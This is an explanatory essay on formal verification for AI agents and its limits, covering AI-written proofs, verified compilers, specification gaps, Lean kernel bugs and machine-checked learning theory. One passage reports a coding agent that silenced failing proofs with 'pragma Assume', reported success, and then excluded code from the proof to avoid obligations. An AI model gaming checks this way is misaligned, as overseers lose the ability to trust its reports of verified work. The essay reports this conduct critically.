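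According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers took an existing fuzz test and compiled it with its library into a RISC-V program. They stated the test's expected outcome as a property of that program, namely that it exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote a proof, and Rocq's kernel checked it. Claude proved the property for 239 entry points in 123 libraries over a few weeks. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove.

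The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. People have to read only the statement of the property and the model of the machine.

The approach is clever because it uses existing fuzz tests as partial specifications, with little extra work. To verify 123 libraries in the traditional way, someone would first have to write a full specification for each. But the resulting theorem is much weaker than seL4's. Applied to the running example, it would show that the agent's program never crashes, but a program that always returned action 0 would also pass. The guarantee also covers only the code that an entry point can reach.

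The same project produced some stronger results. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, with a proof that it matches a formal account of how Python programs behave. CPython, the standard interpreter, has no formal specification that a proof could refer to, so the researchers checked the account by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were edge cases the researchers already knew about.

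The proof attempts also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for the bugs it found, so some of the proofs apply to repaired versions of the libraries.

The machine model is limited to one processor thread, a fixed amount of memory, and statically linked programs. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with several threads and dynamic linking. The RISC-V proof is about one particular binary, so it does not apply to the same C source compiled for x86. A proof about source code, combined with a verified compiler, would hold for every processor the compiler supports, but a proof about a binary does not depend on any compiler and works for code in any language.

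The security company Zellic and its collaborator V12 began work on x86 in mid-September 2026. Six weeks later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a Lean proof about a complete run of a Linux program, from the system call that starts it to the one that ends it. The team used AI models under expert guidance. Much of the difficulty came from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which runs a lot of code before a program's own code begins. A plain C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before that point as one with the simpler library musl on RISC-V. For example, glibc calls a string comparison function at startup. The version it selects on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while musl's RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 branches.

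Under Zellic's theorem, every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. A run may instead crash or get stuck during startup, but the theorem limits what it can output in that case. Leip lists several assumptions, including that the program runs on the same model of processor as the team's test machine and that the operating system never refuses a request for memory. Like the RISC-V proofs, the theorem covers only single-threaded programs. The result is narrow, but x86 is among the hardest instruction sets to model, and later proofs can reuse the x86 model.

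In November a Google team published a proof that starts much closer to a theorem about an ideal object. Cryptographers have studied the messaging app Signal's protocol on paper, with idealised parties who follow its rules exactly. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of `libsignal`, the reference implementation, at the level of ARM machine code. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. The team did not modify the library to make it easier to verify.

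In Chaudhuri and colleagues' system, one AI agent writes specifications under human guidance, and a team of other agents writes proofs that Lean's kernel checks. They report about 6.5 million lines of proof that depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. That ratio of about 250 to 1 is excellent, but the trusted text still has more lines than seL4's C code.

AI-written proofs now connect security theorems about the Signal protocol to a library that many people use. This is the closest precedent for what an agent would need, because a protocol's security theorem, like a regret bound, is about an abstract procedure in an idealised environment.

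### What proofs cost now

The most detailed accounts of the effort this kind of work takes come from Hickey's project, which covers an application, a compiler and a processor design. The compiler takes 5,067 lines of Lean and has a simulation proof for each of its control constructs. The operating layer and application together take another 11,001 lines. The repository history for the whole stack spans seven days. Hickey measured the agents' work and his own for just under five days at the end of the wider project, which also included a large body of mathematics. In that time the agents added about 57,000 lines of Lean, and Hickey worked for about 37 hours. He reviewed no proofs and spent his time on what the theorems should say and on design decisions. For each specification, the agents gave him a simpler statement and a proof that the specification implies it.

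Hickey also tried to measure the overhead of verification. He withdrew his figure the same day he circulated it within the project, because a second run had changed it by a factor of 52. One of his three runs gave an overhead of between 10 and 100 times, a range the original figure had seemed to rule out. Proofs clearly take far fewer resources to produce than they used to, but no exact ratio is reliable yet.

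Hardware is still harder to verify than software. Hickey's three hardware checkers, each written by a different AI agent, gave conflicting results twice during the project. He could not use Lean's kernel throughout because, as of August 2026, no public tool could translate general circuit descriptions into Lean. No one has yet run a program on the finished chip, which the manufacturer expects to deliver in May 2027.

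In 2009, a proof covering 8,700 lines of C took a team of specialists years. In 2026, it took only a few weeks to prove a weaker property of more than a hundred libraries. The effort increasingly lies in the specification and the models of the machine, which people must still read and judge. Developers building an agent can reuse parts of an existing stack, but they have to write the agent's specification themselves.

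### What a proof for an agent could reuse

Everything below the agent's own code is reusable in principle. A programmer could write the action-choosing loop in C, prove that it returns a best action, and compile it with CompCert. Or an AI system could prove the same thing directly about the machine code, using one of the new models of RISC-V, ARM or x86. Either approach would give a theorem such as "whatever ordinary numbers are in the array, these instructions return the position of a largest one". This is a small job with the methods of 2026. VeriPhy already reuses a stack in this way for controllers, carrying safety proofs for physical systems down to machine code through CakeML.

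These stacks lack parts that agents with large neural networks need. Such agents do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which run thousands of threads at once, whereas the Anthropic and Zellic models cover a single thread on an ordinary processor. Fonseca mentions in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the start-up SF-Tensor is formalising PTX, NVIDIA's low-level language for GPUs, in Lean to prove GPU programs correct. Proofs about GPU code could use such a model in the way that proofs about ordinary code use the RISC-V and ARM models.

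None of the stacks in this section has contained a component that learns. A compiler's theorem would apply to a program with a neural network, but it would treat the network's weights as data, like the three numbers in the agent's array, and would hold even if the weights were useless. Wilding could prove that the Nim program plays correctly because mathematicians know a short rule for finding a winning move, and the specification could include it. People train a network when they have no such rule, so the specification has to cover the training procedure or measurable properties of the finished weights.

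## What can still be wrong when every proof checks?

Even if an AI system delivers the agent's action-choosing program with a complete proof that Lean accepts, the program may still misbehave for one of four reasons, all of which engineers and mathematicians have encountered. The specification may describe the wrong behavior. A definition in it may be weaker than its name suggests. The proof checker may have accepted an invalid proof. Or the fault may be in something the proof doesn't cover, such as the code that prints the compiled program.

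### Specifications that leave out what matters

In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, both ends compute their encryption keys by hashing a shared secret $K$, a value $H$ from the opening exchange, a letter $X$ that identifies the key, and a session identifier, in that order. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language whose programs the tool GNATprove can verify. In the SSH program, the agent put $X$ before $H$, and GNATprove still proved everything required. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, also appeared to work because that stage depends only on $H$, but the first encrypted packet failed.

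The proofs were correct, but for SSH they showed only that the program never overflows, reads outside an array or uses an uninitialised value. None of these properties depends on the order of the hashed fields. An encoder for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM had a similar defect. It packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right only for the smallest parameter set. Published test inputs for that set passed, and those for the larger sets exposed the error. GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations across the whole collection, but that total gives little idea of which properties were proved.

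The agents also reduced what had to be proved when they could not prove it. In an early version of the ML-KEM code, one agent got rid of failing proof obligations with `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a claim without proof, and then reported success. Philipp forbade this, and the agent began excluding code from the proof instead. Some code has to be excluded, so Philipp could not ban exclusions automatically and relied on human review.

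People usually notice when a specification demands too much, because the proof fails. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of stating Fermat's Last Theorem as $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and all $n\ge 3$. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false and any attempt to prove it will fail. A specification that demands too little causes no such failure, because it makes the proof easier. Both SPARK defects went undetected for this reason.

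Anyone who starts from a published theorem about an agent must also translate it into a formal language. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn that an AI translator may change an argument until Lean accepts it, so that Lean's acceptance is no evidence that the original is correct. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch matters less for a chain of proof than for someone checking the written argument, because a Lean proof establishes its own statement whatever method it uses, and only the statement has to match the original. But Bastounis and colleagues also rank resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose as harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. No program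 can be relied on to certify in general that the statements match, so people have to judge it.

### Definitions that say less than their names

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 concerns choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If a person's preferences satisfy axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, then some utility function on outcomes represents them, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalises the theorem in Lean and then applies it to AI. A section called "Reward Learning with Provable Guarantees" promises "end-to-end formal guarantees from data to aligned behavior". The code printed in the paper's AI sections delivers much less:

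| Name in the code | What the name or comment suggests | What the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| `datasetCoverage` | The data cover the space of preferences | The dataset has at least one comparison |
| `IsPrefRel` | The preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms | Completeness and transitivity only |
| `vnm_utility_construction` | A utility function that represents given preferences | 0 for every outcome |
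| `safetyConstraint` | The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes | For any lottery that risks catastrophe, some lottery is at least as good |

Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so the safety constraint holds for all complete preferences, including those that rank guaranteed catastrophe first.

The main result on reward learning is that a reward model satisfies `IsPrefRel` if it fits a consistent dataset with sufficient coverage. Li declares this result with the keyword `axiom`, so Lean accepts it without a proof. If a model's preferences always came from its utility function, the result would be easy to prove without using the data, because any two real numbers can be ordered.

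But the code lets a user set a model's preferences separately from its utility function, which makes the axiom false. Take two different lotteries $p$ and $q$, a dataset whose only entry says that $p$ beats $q$, and a model that ranks $p$ above $q$ and makes no other comparison. The dataset is nonempty and consistent, and the model fits it, so the axiom applies. The axiom implies that the model's preferences are complete, so the model must rank $p$ at least as high as $p$, which it does not. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a Lean file that uses this axiom could also "prove" that an agent never does harm.

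Comments in the code describe the coverage test as simplified and the utility function as a placeholder, and Li does prove that comparing expected utilities satisfies independence. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so running it would reveal the assumed result, but not the weak definitions, which are valid Lean.

### When the checker is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd $N$ by $3N+1$ always reaches 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof even though it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains how this happened.

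A bug in Lean's kernel made it possible to prove `False`, from which every other statement follows. It affected data types defined in terms of a container of themselves, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of smaller trees. The kernel processes such a definition by building a simpler auxiliary type. If the container had a parameter that none of its data fields mentioned, the auxiliary type left that parameter out and the kernel never checked it fully. A badly typed expression in that parameter could then lead to a proof of `False`. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, but a program can send a definition to the kernel directly. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a few lines and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

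The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda inspected the place that the kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted the expression hidden there. That bug had just been reported and fixed.

Independent checkers are the standard defence against kernel bugs. A June presentation from Lean (2026) argues that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Paulson (2026), responding to the Collatz episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He compared the practice to towing a spare car that doesn't start when the first one breaks down. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases. An AI system at OpenAI had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and the independent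 checker nanoda caught all of them. But the August release notes from Lean (2026) include another bogus proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted. A second checker clearly helps, but it may have the same bugs as the first.

By October the developers had a better answer, a kernel called con-leche that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of Joachim Breitner (De Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a proof of `False` if the set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that theorem, which leaves some circularity, and con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler. Breitner therefore had AI translate it into Rust and prove that the Rust version refines the original algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way. Con-leche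 is also fast, checking Lean's whole mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people checked the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. De Moura, quoted in a security advisory (Openwall 2026), expects exploits of kernel bugs to keep happening. So far, the agents in Philipp's project have gotten around proofs by much simpler means.

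### Faults outside the proof

Compiler testing gave an early picture of where verified software fails. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and compares how they behave when built with different compilers. The few bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in its unverified parts and in its model of the PowerPC processor, which didn't limit a number that has to fit into 16 bits. About six years of processor time spent testing the version then under development found no case where it generated wrong code.

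Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs. Most were in the thin unverified layer between the verified protocol code and the operating system, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. None was in the protocol code itself. Some of the bugs crashed servers or produced wrong results.

In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) repeated this kind of test on Axon, a compiler that an AI agent wrote and verified in Lean. Axon's proofs cover the translation from a source program to a data structure representing assembly code, but not the printer that turns this structure into text or the model of what each ARM instruction does. Rinard's system generated random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, ran each one in the model and on a real processor, and compared the results.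 In the first half hour, 82% of 8,200 sequences exposed a defect.

That figure overstates the problem, because a single faulty instruction can cause a mismatch in any sequence that contains it. An AI agent removed all the defects with five repairs, at a cost of about $19, and the next 4,600 sequences ran without a mismatch. One defect was in the printer, which sometimes wrote a result to a fixed register instead of the one specified in the program. Another was in the machine model, which reversed the order of negative floating-point numbers. For an agent with estimates of −0.3 and −0.7, the proof would have described a machine that ranks −0.7 higher.

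Axon's optimisation passes have no proofs, but each produces a certificate that its change was valid, and a verified checker discards any change whose certificate fails. Testing triggered many rejections, and about half of the repairs in the main round of tests loosened a checker that was rejecting valid certificates. None of these faults could produce wrong code, since the worst outcome was a missed optimisation.

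The software that runs verified code or displays proofs can also be faulty. According to the blog kirancodes.me, fuzz testing an agent-written, verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the verified code depends on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a text-handling function that made Lean's editor show check marks beside a nonsensical proof, although the kernel's logic was sound.

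### Auditing a proof that an AI wrote

The Lean manual advises users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs like malicious ones. It recommends comparator, a tool that checks that a submitted proof uses only permitted axioms and establishes a statement the user has supplied separately.

The Xena Project's post recommends asking four questions about any Lean repository, especially an AI-written one:

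1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Compiling can be a serious obstacle. To compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the post's author had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Li's assumed result would fail the third question because nothing in the code proves it.

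Machines can mostly take over all of these checks except matching the formal statement to the intended one. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, according to a Xena Project post, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

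Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an AI-written website's audit of its own 26 Lean files using the four questions. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now relied on an axiom that the site's pages had left out. Thirteen descriptions on the site claimed more than the files proved. The audit was small, but as the other cases would suggest, the errors were mismatches between the words and the formal statements.

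### How well the usual defence works for an agent

Defenders of formal verification can reply to all these cases that verified software has far fewer bugs, and that these cluster at assumptions its developers had stated, so testers know where to look. They can add that using several independent kernels and having a person carefully read the top statement deals with most of the remaining problems. The record of CompCert and Axon supports this reply, and it works well for the lower links of an agent's chain of proof. "Return an action with the highest estimate" is easy to read, and Rinard's method can test the model of the processor against the processor itself.

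This kind of comparison works less well for the agent's goals. Philipp could compare the SSH program with OpenSSH and the FrodoKEM encoder with published test data, but nobody has a similar reference for what people want to check a reward function against.

The top statement is also harder to read, because a regret bound can be short and still depend entirely on the definition of reward. Suppose the reward is a placeholder that always returns 0, as the utility function in Li's code does. Then every policy has value 0, so regret is always 0 and any regret bound holds, even for an agent that acts at random. Every kernel would accept the proof, and `#print axioms` would show nothing unusual.

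A definition of an agent's goals can also point the wrong way. Li's code includes a "deference principle", which according to its comment makes the AI respect clear human preferences:

$$\big(\forall r,\;\; \mathit{humanPrefs}\;p\;r \to \mathit{humanPrefs}\;q\;r\big)\;\to\;\mathit{pref}\;p\;q$$

In the paper, $\mathit{pref}\;p\;q$ means that the AI considers $p$ at least as good as $q$. Suppose $\mathit{humanPrefs}$ is read the same way, with $p$ a car crash and $q$ a safe arrival. If people consider something no better than a crash, they also consider it no better than a safe arrival, so the condition on the left holds. The principle then requires the AI to rank the crash at least as high as the safe arrival. No checker could detect this reversal, because the code never specifies the direction in which to read $\mathit{humanPrefs}$.

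As a safeguard, a developer can also require a proof that some bad agent violates the guarantee. The regret bound with zero reward and Li's safety constraint would both fail this test, because no agent violates either. The developer can also require a proof that at least one realistic environment satisfies the theorem's assumptions, since contradictory assumptions make any guarantee true. Hickey asks for a simpler statement that the specification provably implies, which serves a similar purpose. AI has made these extra proofs easy to produce.

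These tests catch empty guarantees, but a guarantee that passes them may still be about the wrong reward function or the wrong environment. Developers can measure whether cars in a simulator or on a road brake as a driving model assumes. It is harder to measure whether a reward function captures what people want, and a theorem about regret takes the reward function as given.

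## Which theorems about learning have been machine-checked?

Once the rewards and environment are fixed, the next thing to check is the theorem about the agent, which is link 1 in the chain of proof. Before about 2020, nearly all such theorems existed only on paper. Proof assistants have since checked many textbook results about planning, learning and regret, and in 2026 they began checking new research results. Very few of these proofs are about runnable code.

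### Planning in a known environment

An agent that knows every transition probability and reward in an MDP can plan without learning anything. One method is value iteration, which starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeats the update

$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_n(s')\big)$$

*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) proves in Rocq that, for any finite MDP, value iteration converges to the values of an optimal policy. In the proof, two value functions that differ by at most $d$ in every state differ by at most $\gamma d$ after an update, because only the discounted future term differs. Repeated updates therefore converge to the one value function that the update leaves unchanged. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, so after 100 updates the error is at most $10\times 0.9^{100}$, or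 less than 0.0003.

CertRL also covers policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. A proof on paper usually handles the limits with small error terms, which are tedious to formalise. Vajjha and colleagues avoid them with a rule: if $F$ preserves order and $x\le F(x)$, then $x$ is at most the limit of applying $F$ repeatedly. Suppose that following a new policy for one step and then reverting to the old one does at least as well as following the old one throughout. By this rule, following the new policy forever also does at least as well as following the old one.

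Real programs stop after finitely many rounds, and for that case CertRL proves that $V_n$ is exactly the best achievable value in a task that lasts $n$ steps. The stated reason for the project was that methods for safe reinforcement learning leave the learner's implementation in the trusted base. CertRL only begins to remove the implementation from that base, because its values are exact real numbers that no program can store.

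In 2022, Maximilian Schäffeler and Mohammad Abdulaziz used Isabelle to verify value and policy iteration and derive executable programs that were fast enough for standard test problems. In 2025, they verified an approximate form of policy iteration for MDPs whose states are combinations of many variables. This algorithm relies on solutions to linear programs. Verified code checks those solutions, so the solver that finds them can remain unverified. A related project has verified a floating-point solver that uses interval iteration.

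### Learning from experience

If an agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, its estimates depend on what it happens to observe. In Q-learning, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, arrives in $s'$ and updates one estimate:

$$q_{t+1}(s,a)=q_t(s,a)+\alpha_t\big(r+\gamma\max_b q_t(s',b)-q_t(s,a)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha_t$ controls how far the estimate moves. Suppose the estimate is 0.7, the reward is 0, the highest estimate in the next state is 0.5 and $\gamma=0.9$. The target is then $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so with a step size of 0.1 the estimate falls to 0.675.

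Early formalisation work aimed at Dvoretzky's theorem, a general result that gives conditions under which a noisy sequence of estimates converges to its target. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (Vajjha, 2022) describes a Rocq proof alongside CertRL, and Mark Chevallier completed an Isabelle proof in 2024. Chevallier thought that a convergence proof for Q-learning was then very close, but Zhang disagrees. Dvoretzky's theorem readily covers an older version of Q-learning, in which the step size depends on how often the agent has tried that action in that state. Most programs now use a step size that depends only on the time step $t$. For these, a proof must also show that the step sizes each state–action pair receives add up to infinity, which is hard to formalise.

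Zhang's Lean proof of November 2025 covers the modern version. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a fixed policy for choosing actions during learning. Under that policy, every state–action pair must be reachable from every other, and the agent must not be locked into visiting pairs in a regular cycle. The step sizes are $\alpha_t=1/(t+2)^{\nu}$, with $\nu$ strictly between 2/3 and 1. The proof shows that $q_t$ converges to the optimal values $q^*$ with probability 1.

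A never-ending version of the five-cell corridor satisfies these assumptions if a fair coin decides every step and walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is. An agent that acts on its current estimates while learning does not satisfy them, because its policy changes with those estimates. Zhang expects that case to need major changes to the framework. The theorem therefore covers an agent that explores by a fixed rule and later uses what it has learned.

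Zhang proved a similar result for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates how well a fixed policy performs. The estimated value of state $s$ is $x(s)\cdot w$, where $x(s)$ is a list of features and $w$ a list of learned weights:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha_t\big(r+\gamma\, x(s')\cdot w_t-x(s)\cdot w_t\big)\,x(s)$$

This theorem requires the same conditions on the states and step sizes, and also that the features are linearly independent. The weights then converge to a particular limit, but if the features cannot represent the true values, the values computed from those limiting weights will be wrong for some states.

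### How the convergence proof works

The proof follows a measure $z_t\ge 0$ of how far the estimates are from their target. For independent samples, it shows that after enough steps

$$\mathbb{E}[z_{t+1}\mid \text{history up to } t]\;\le\;(1-T_t)\,z_t+C\,T_t^2$$

where $C$ is a constant and $T_t$ is proportional to the step size. On average, each step removes a fraction $T_t$ of the error and adds noise of order $T_t^2$. If the $T_t$ add up to infinity, the learner never runs out of corrections. If their squares have a finite sum, the total noise is limited. A special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which Zhang also proved in Lean, then says that $z_t$ converges to 0 with probability 1.

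For Q-learning, Zhang measures error with the squared $p$-norm, which raises the error for each state–action pair to the power $p$ before adding them up. The average update shrinks the largest error, but the argument needs a smooth function, and the maximum is not smooth everywhere. The squared $p$-norm is smooth and, for large $p$, close to the squared maximum. The power must be large enough that $\gamma' N^{1/p}<1$, where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\gamma'$ is the factor by which the average update shrinks the largest error. In the corridor there are 10 pairs, and the agent visits each a tenth of the time. With $\gamma=0.9$, this gives $\gamma'=1-0.1\times(1-0.9)=0.99$, so $p$ must be at least 230. No program has to compute this norm, because it appears only in the proof.

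An agent's experiences are not independent, since the next state depends on the current one. The proof therefore groups steps into longer and longer stretches. As the stretches grow, the agent's starting point matters less and the total update over each stretch approaches its long-run average. This grouping is why the proof requires $\nu>2/3$. For independent samples, the proof allows any positive step sizes that satisfy the two conditions on sums.

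"With probability 1" also requires a probability distribution over infinitely long histories. Papers on reinforcement learning usually assume this distribution exists without proving it. Zhang uses a result in Lean's mathematics library, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which builds the distribution from the starting and transition probabilities. Even with that theorem, proving a formula for the expected update given the past took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project, although a human reader would accept the formula at once.

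Some of this difficulty comes from how general the library is. In *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib*, Ying and Degenne (2023) added about 9,200 lines on random processes to the library. Their definition of conditional expectation returns 0 if a quantity is not integrable, so anyone who uses it must prove integrability first or may be reasoning about a meaningless zero.

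### What convergence leaves open

Lean cannot execute Zhang's `noncomputable` update step. The repeated algorithm is defined as a condition on a sequence of real vectors rather than as a program. The sequence must start at a given point and satisfy the update equation exactly at every step. A floating-point program will usually violate that equation as soon as it rounds a number, and the theorem then no longer applies to it.

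The theorem also gives no guarantee at any finite time. Suppose the corridor agent starts with every estimate a million too high, and $\nu=0.75$. Each step removes on average about $0.01\,\alpha_t$ of the excess, so by a rough calculation, reducing the excess to 1 would take 14 billion steps. The theorem still applies to this agent, and would apply even if the estimates started a trillion too high.

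Convergence is useful for an agent that will eventually pick the action with the highest estimate. With probability 1, every error eventually falls and stays below half the gap between the best action and the next best, and from then on the highest estimate belongs to a best action. The theorem does not establish when this happens. Zhang considers convergence rates a straightforward extension, but had not formalised them.

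### Predicting unseen data

A network that estimates rewards may fit its training examples well and still be wrong about new ones. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved a bound on this gap for every function that the learner might choose. Let $f_i$ range over these functions, or over their losses, with no value larger than $b$ in size. For $n$ independent examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from one distribution, the largest gap is

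$$U_n=\sup_i\Big|\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n f_i(x_k)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(x)]\Big|$$

and the theorem says that for every $\varepsilon\ge 0$,

$$\Pr\big(U_n\ge 2\mathfrak{R}_n+\varepsilon\big)\le \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\varepsilon^2 n}{2b^2}\Big)$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match random signs. Each example $x_k$ gets a random sign $\sigma_k$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the average, over all signs and samples, of the largest value of $\big|\frac1n\sum_k\sigma_k f_i(x_k)\big|$ over the class.

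For linear functions whose weights and inputs have length at most 1, the Lean proof shows that the complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is at most $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples, there is a 99% chance that every such function's average on the sample is within about 0.05 of its true average. If the functions instead take the values $b$ and $-b$ and can match any pattern of signs, then $\mathfrak{R}_n=b$ and the theorem allows a gap of $2b$ between the two averages, which is the largest possible. Large neural networks can often memorise random labels, so this bound may give little information about them.

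Sonoda and colleagues also formalised Dudley's entropy integral, a way to bound the complexity of richer classes:

$$\widehat{\mathfrak{R}}_n\le 4\varepsilon+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\varepsilon^{c/2}\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du$$

The left side is the complexity on one particular sample, defined here without the absolute value. $N(u)$ is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within $u$ on that sample. $c$ is an upper bound on the root-mean-square size of the class's functions on the sample, and $\varepsilon$ can be any positive number below $c/2$.

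The work took more than two years. One difficulty was that the largest gap over uncountably many functions may not have a well-defined probability. The proof reduces the problem to a countable subset, but the team had to work out exactly which conditions make this valid because they could not find them stated together in textbooks.

Some research papers now include Lean proofs of new results of this kind. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) proves, in about 4,500 lines, that a learner's error is at most $L+12\sqrt{L\Gamma}+20\Gamma$, where $L$ is the error of the function it is compared with and $\Gamma$ is a complexity term. If $\Gamma=0.0001$, the bound is 0.14 when $L=0.1$ but only 0.002 when $L=0$. The paper notes that an extension added later has no Lean proof. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) identifies one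 bound whose last steps are proved only on paper, so these steps and the extension still need checking by hand.

### Regret

Most formal regret bounds so far concern bandits, which are decision problems with a single state and unknown average rewards. Degenne and Rauber, in *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, cover two classic algorithms. Explore-Then-Commit tries every action a fixed number of times and then keeps the one that looks best. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. In a standard version, it picks the action with the highest

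$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the action's average reward so far and $n_a$ the number of times the agent has tried it. Suppose that by round 104 one action has averaged 0.7 over 100 tries and another 0.3 over 4 tries. Their scores are about 1.0 and 1.8, so the agent tries the second action again. Faber (2025), in *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL*, has verified regret bounds for UCB in Isabelle.

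These bounds apply at finite times, unlike Zhang's theorem, but the algorithms still compute with real numbers. *Lean Machine Learning*, which describes the Lean project, outlines a plan to generate a floating-point version of each algorithm automatically from the real-valued one. That would rule out many of the discrepancies that arise when researchers prove a theorem about pseudocode and then write a separate Python program for their experiments. The theorem would still not apply to the floating-point version. To cover that version, *Lean Machine Learning* suggests proving regret bounds that allow for an error in every operation, which would be more work.

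*An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) gives an algorithm for a problem in which the agent picks $m$ items out of $d$ each round and sees only their total loss. An adversary sets the losses and may react to the agent's earlier choices. For 10 items out of 100 there are about 17 trillion possible sets, and a direct implementation of an earlier algorithm would store a weight for each. The new algorithm stores one number $\theta_i$ per item and picks a set $S$ with probability proportional to $e^{\sum_{i \in S}\theta_i}$. The difficulty was to correct for noisy loss estimates while keeping the distribution in this form. The earlier algorithm's correction involves pairs of items, so Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni replaced it with a larger one that is a sum over single items, and showed that regret still grows at the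 same rate.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, regret after $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{dT\log(K/\delta)}$, where $K$ is the number of possible sets. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor when $\delta$ is small and $T$ is large. This result answered an open question, and the paper comes with a Lean formalisation.

### Regret proofs that assume part of the argument

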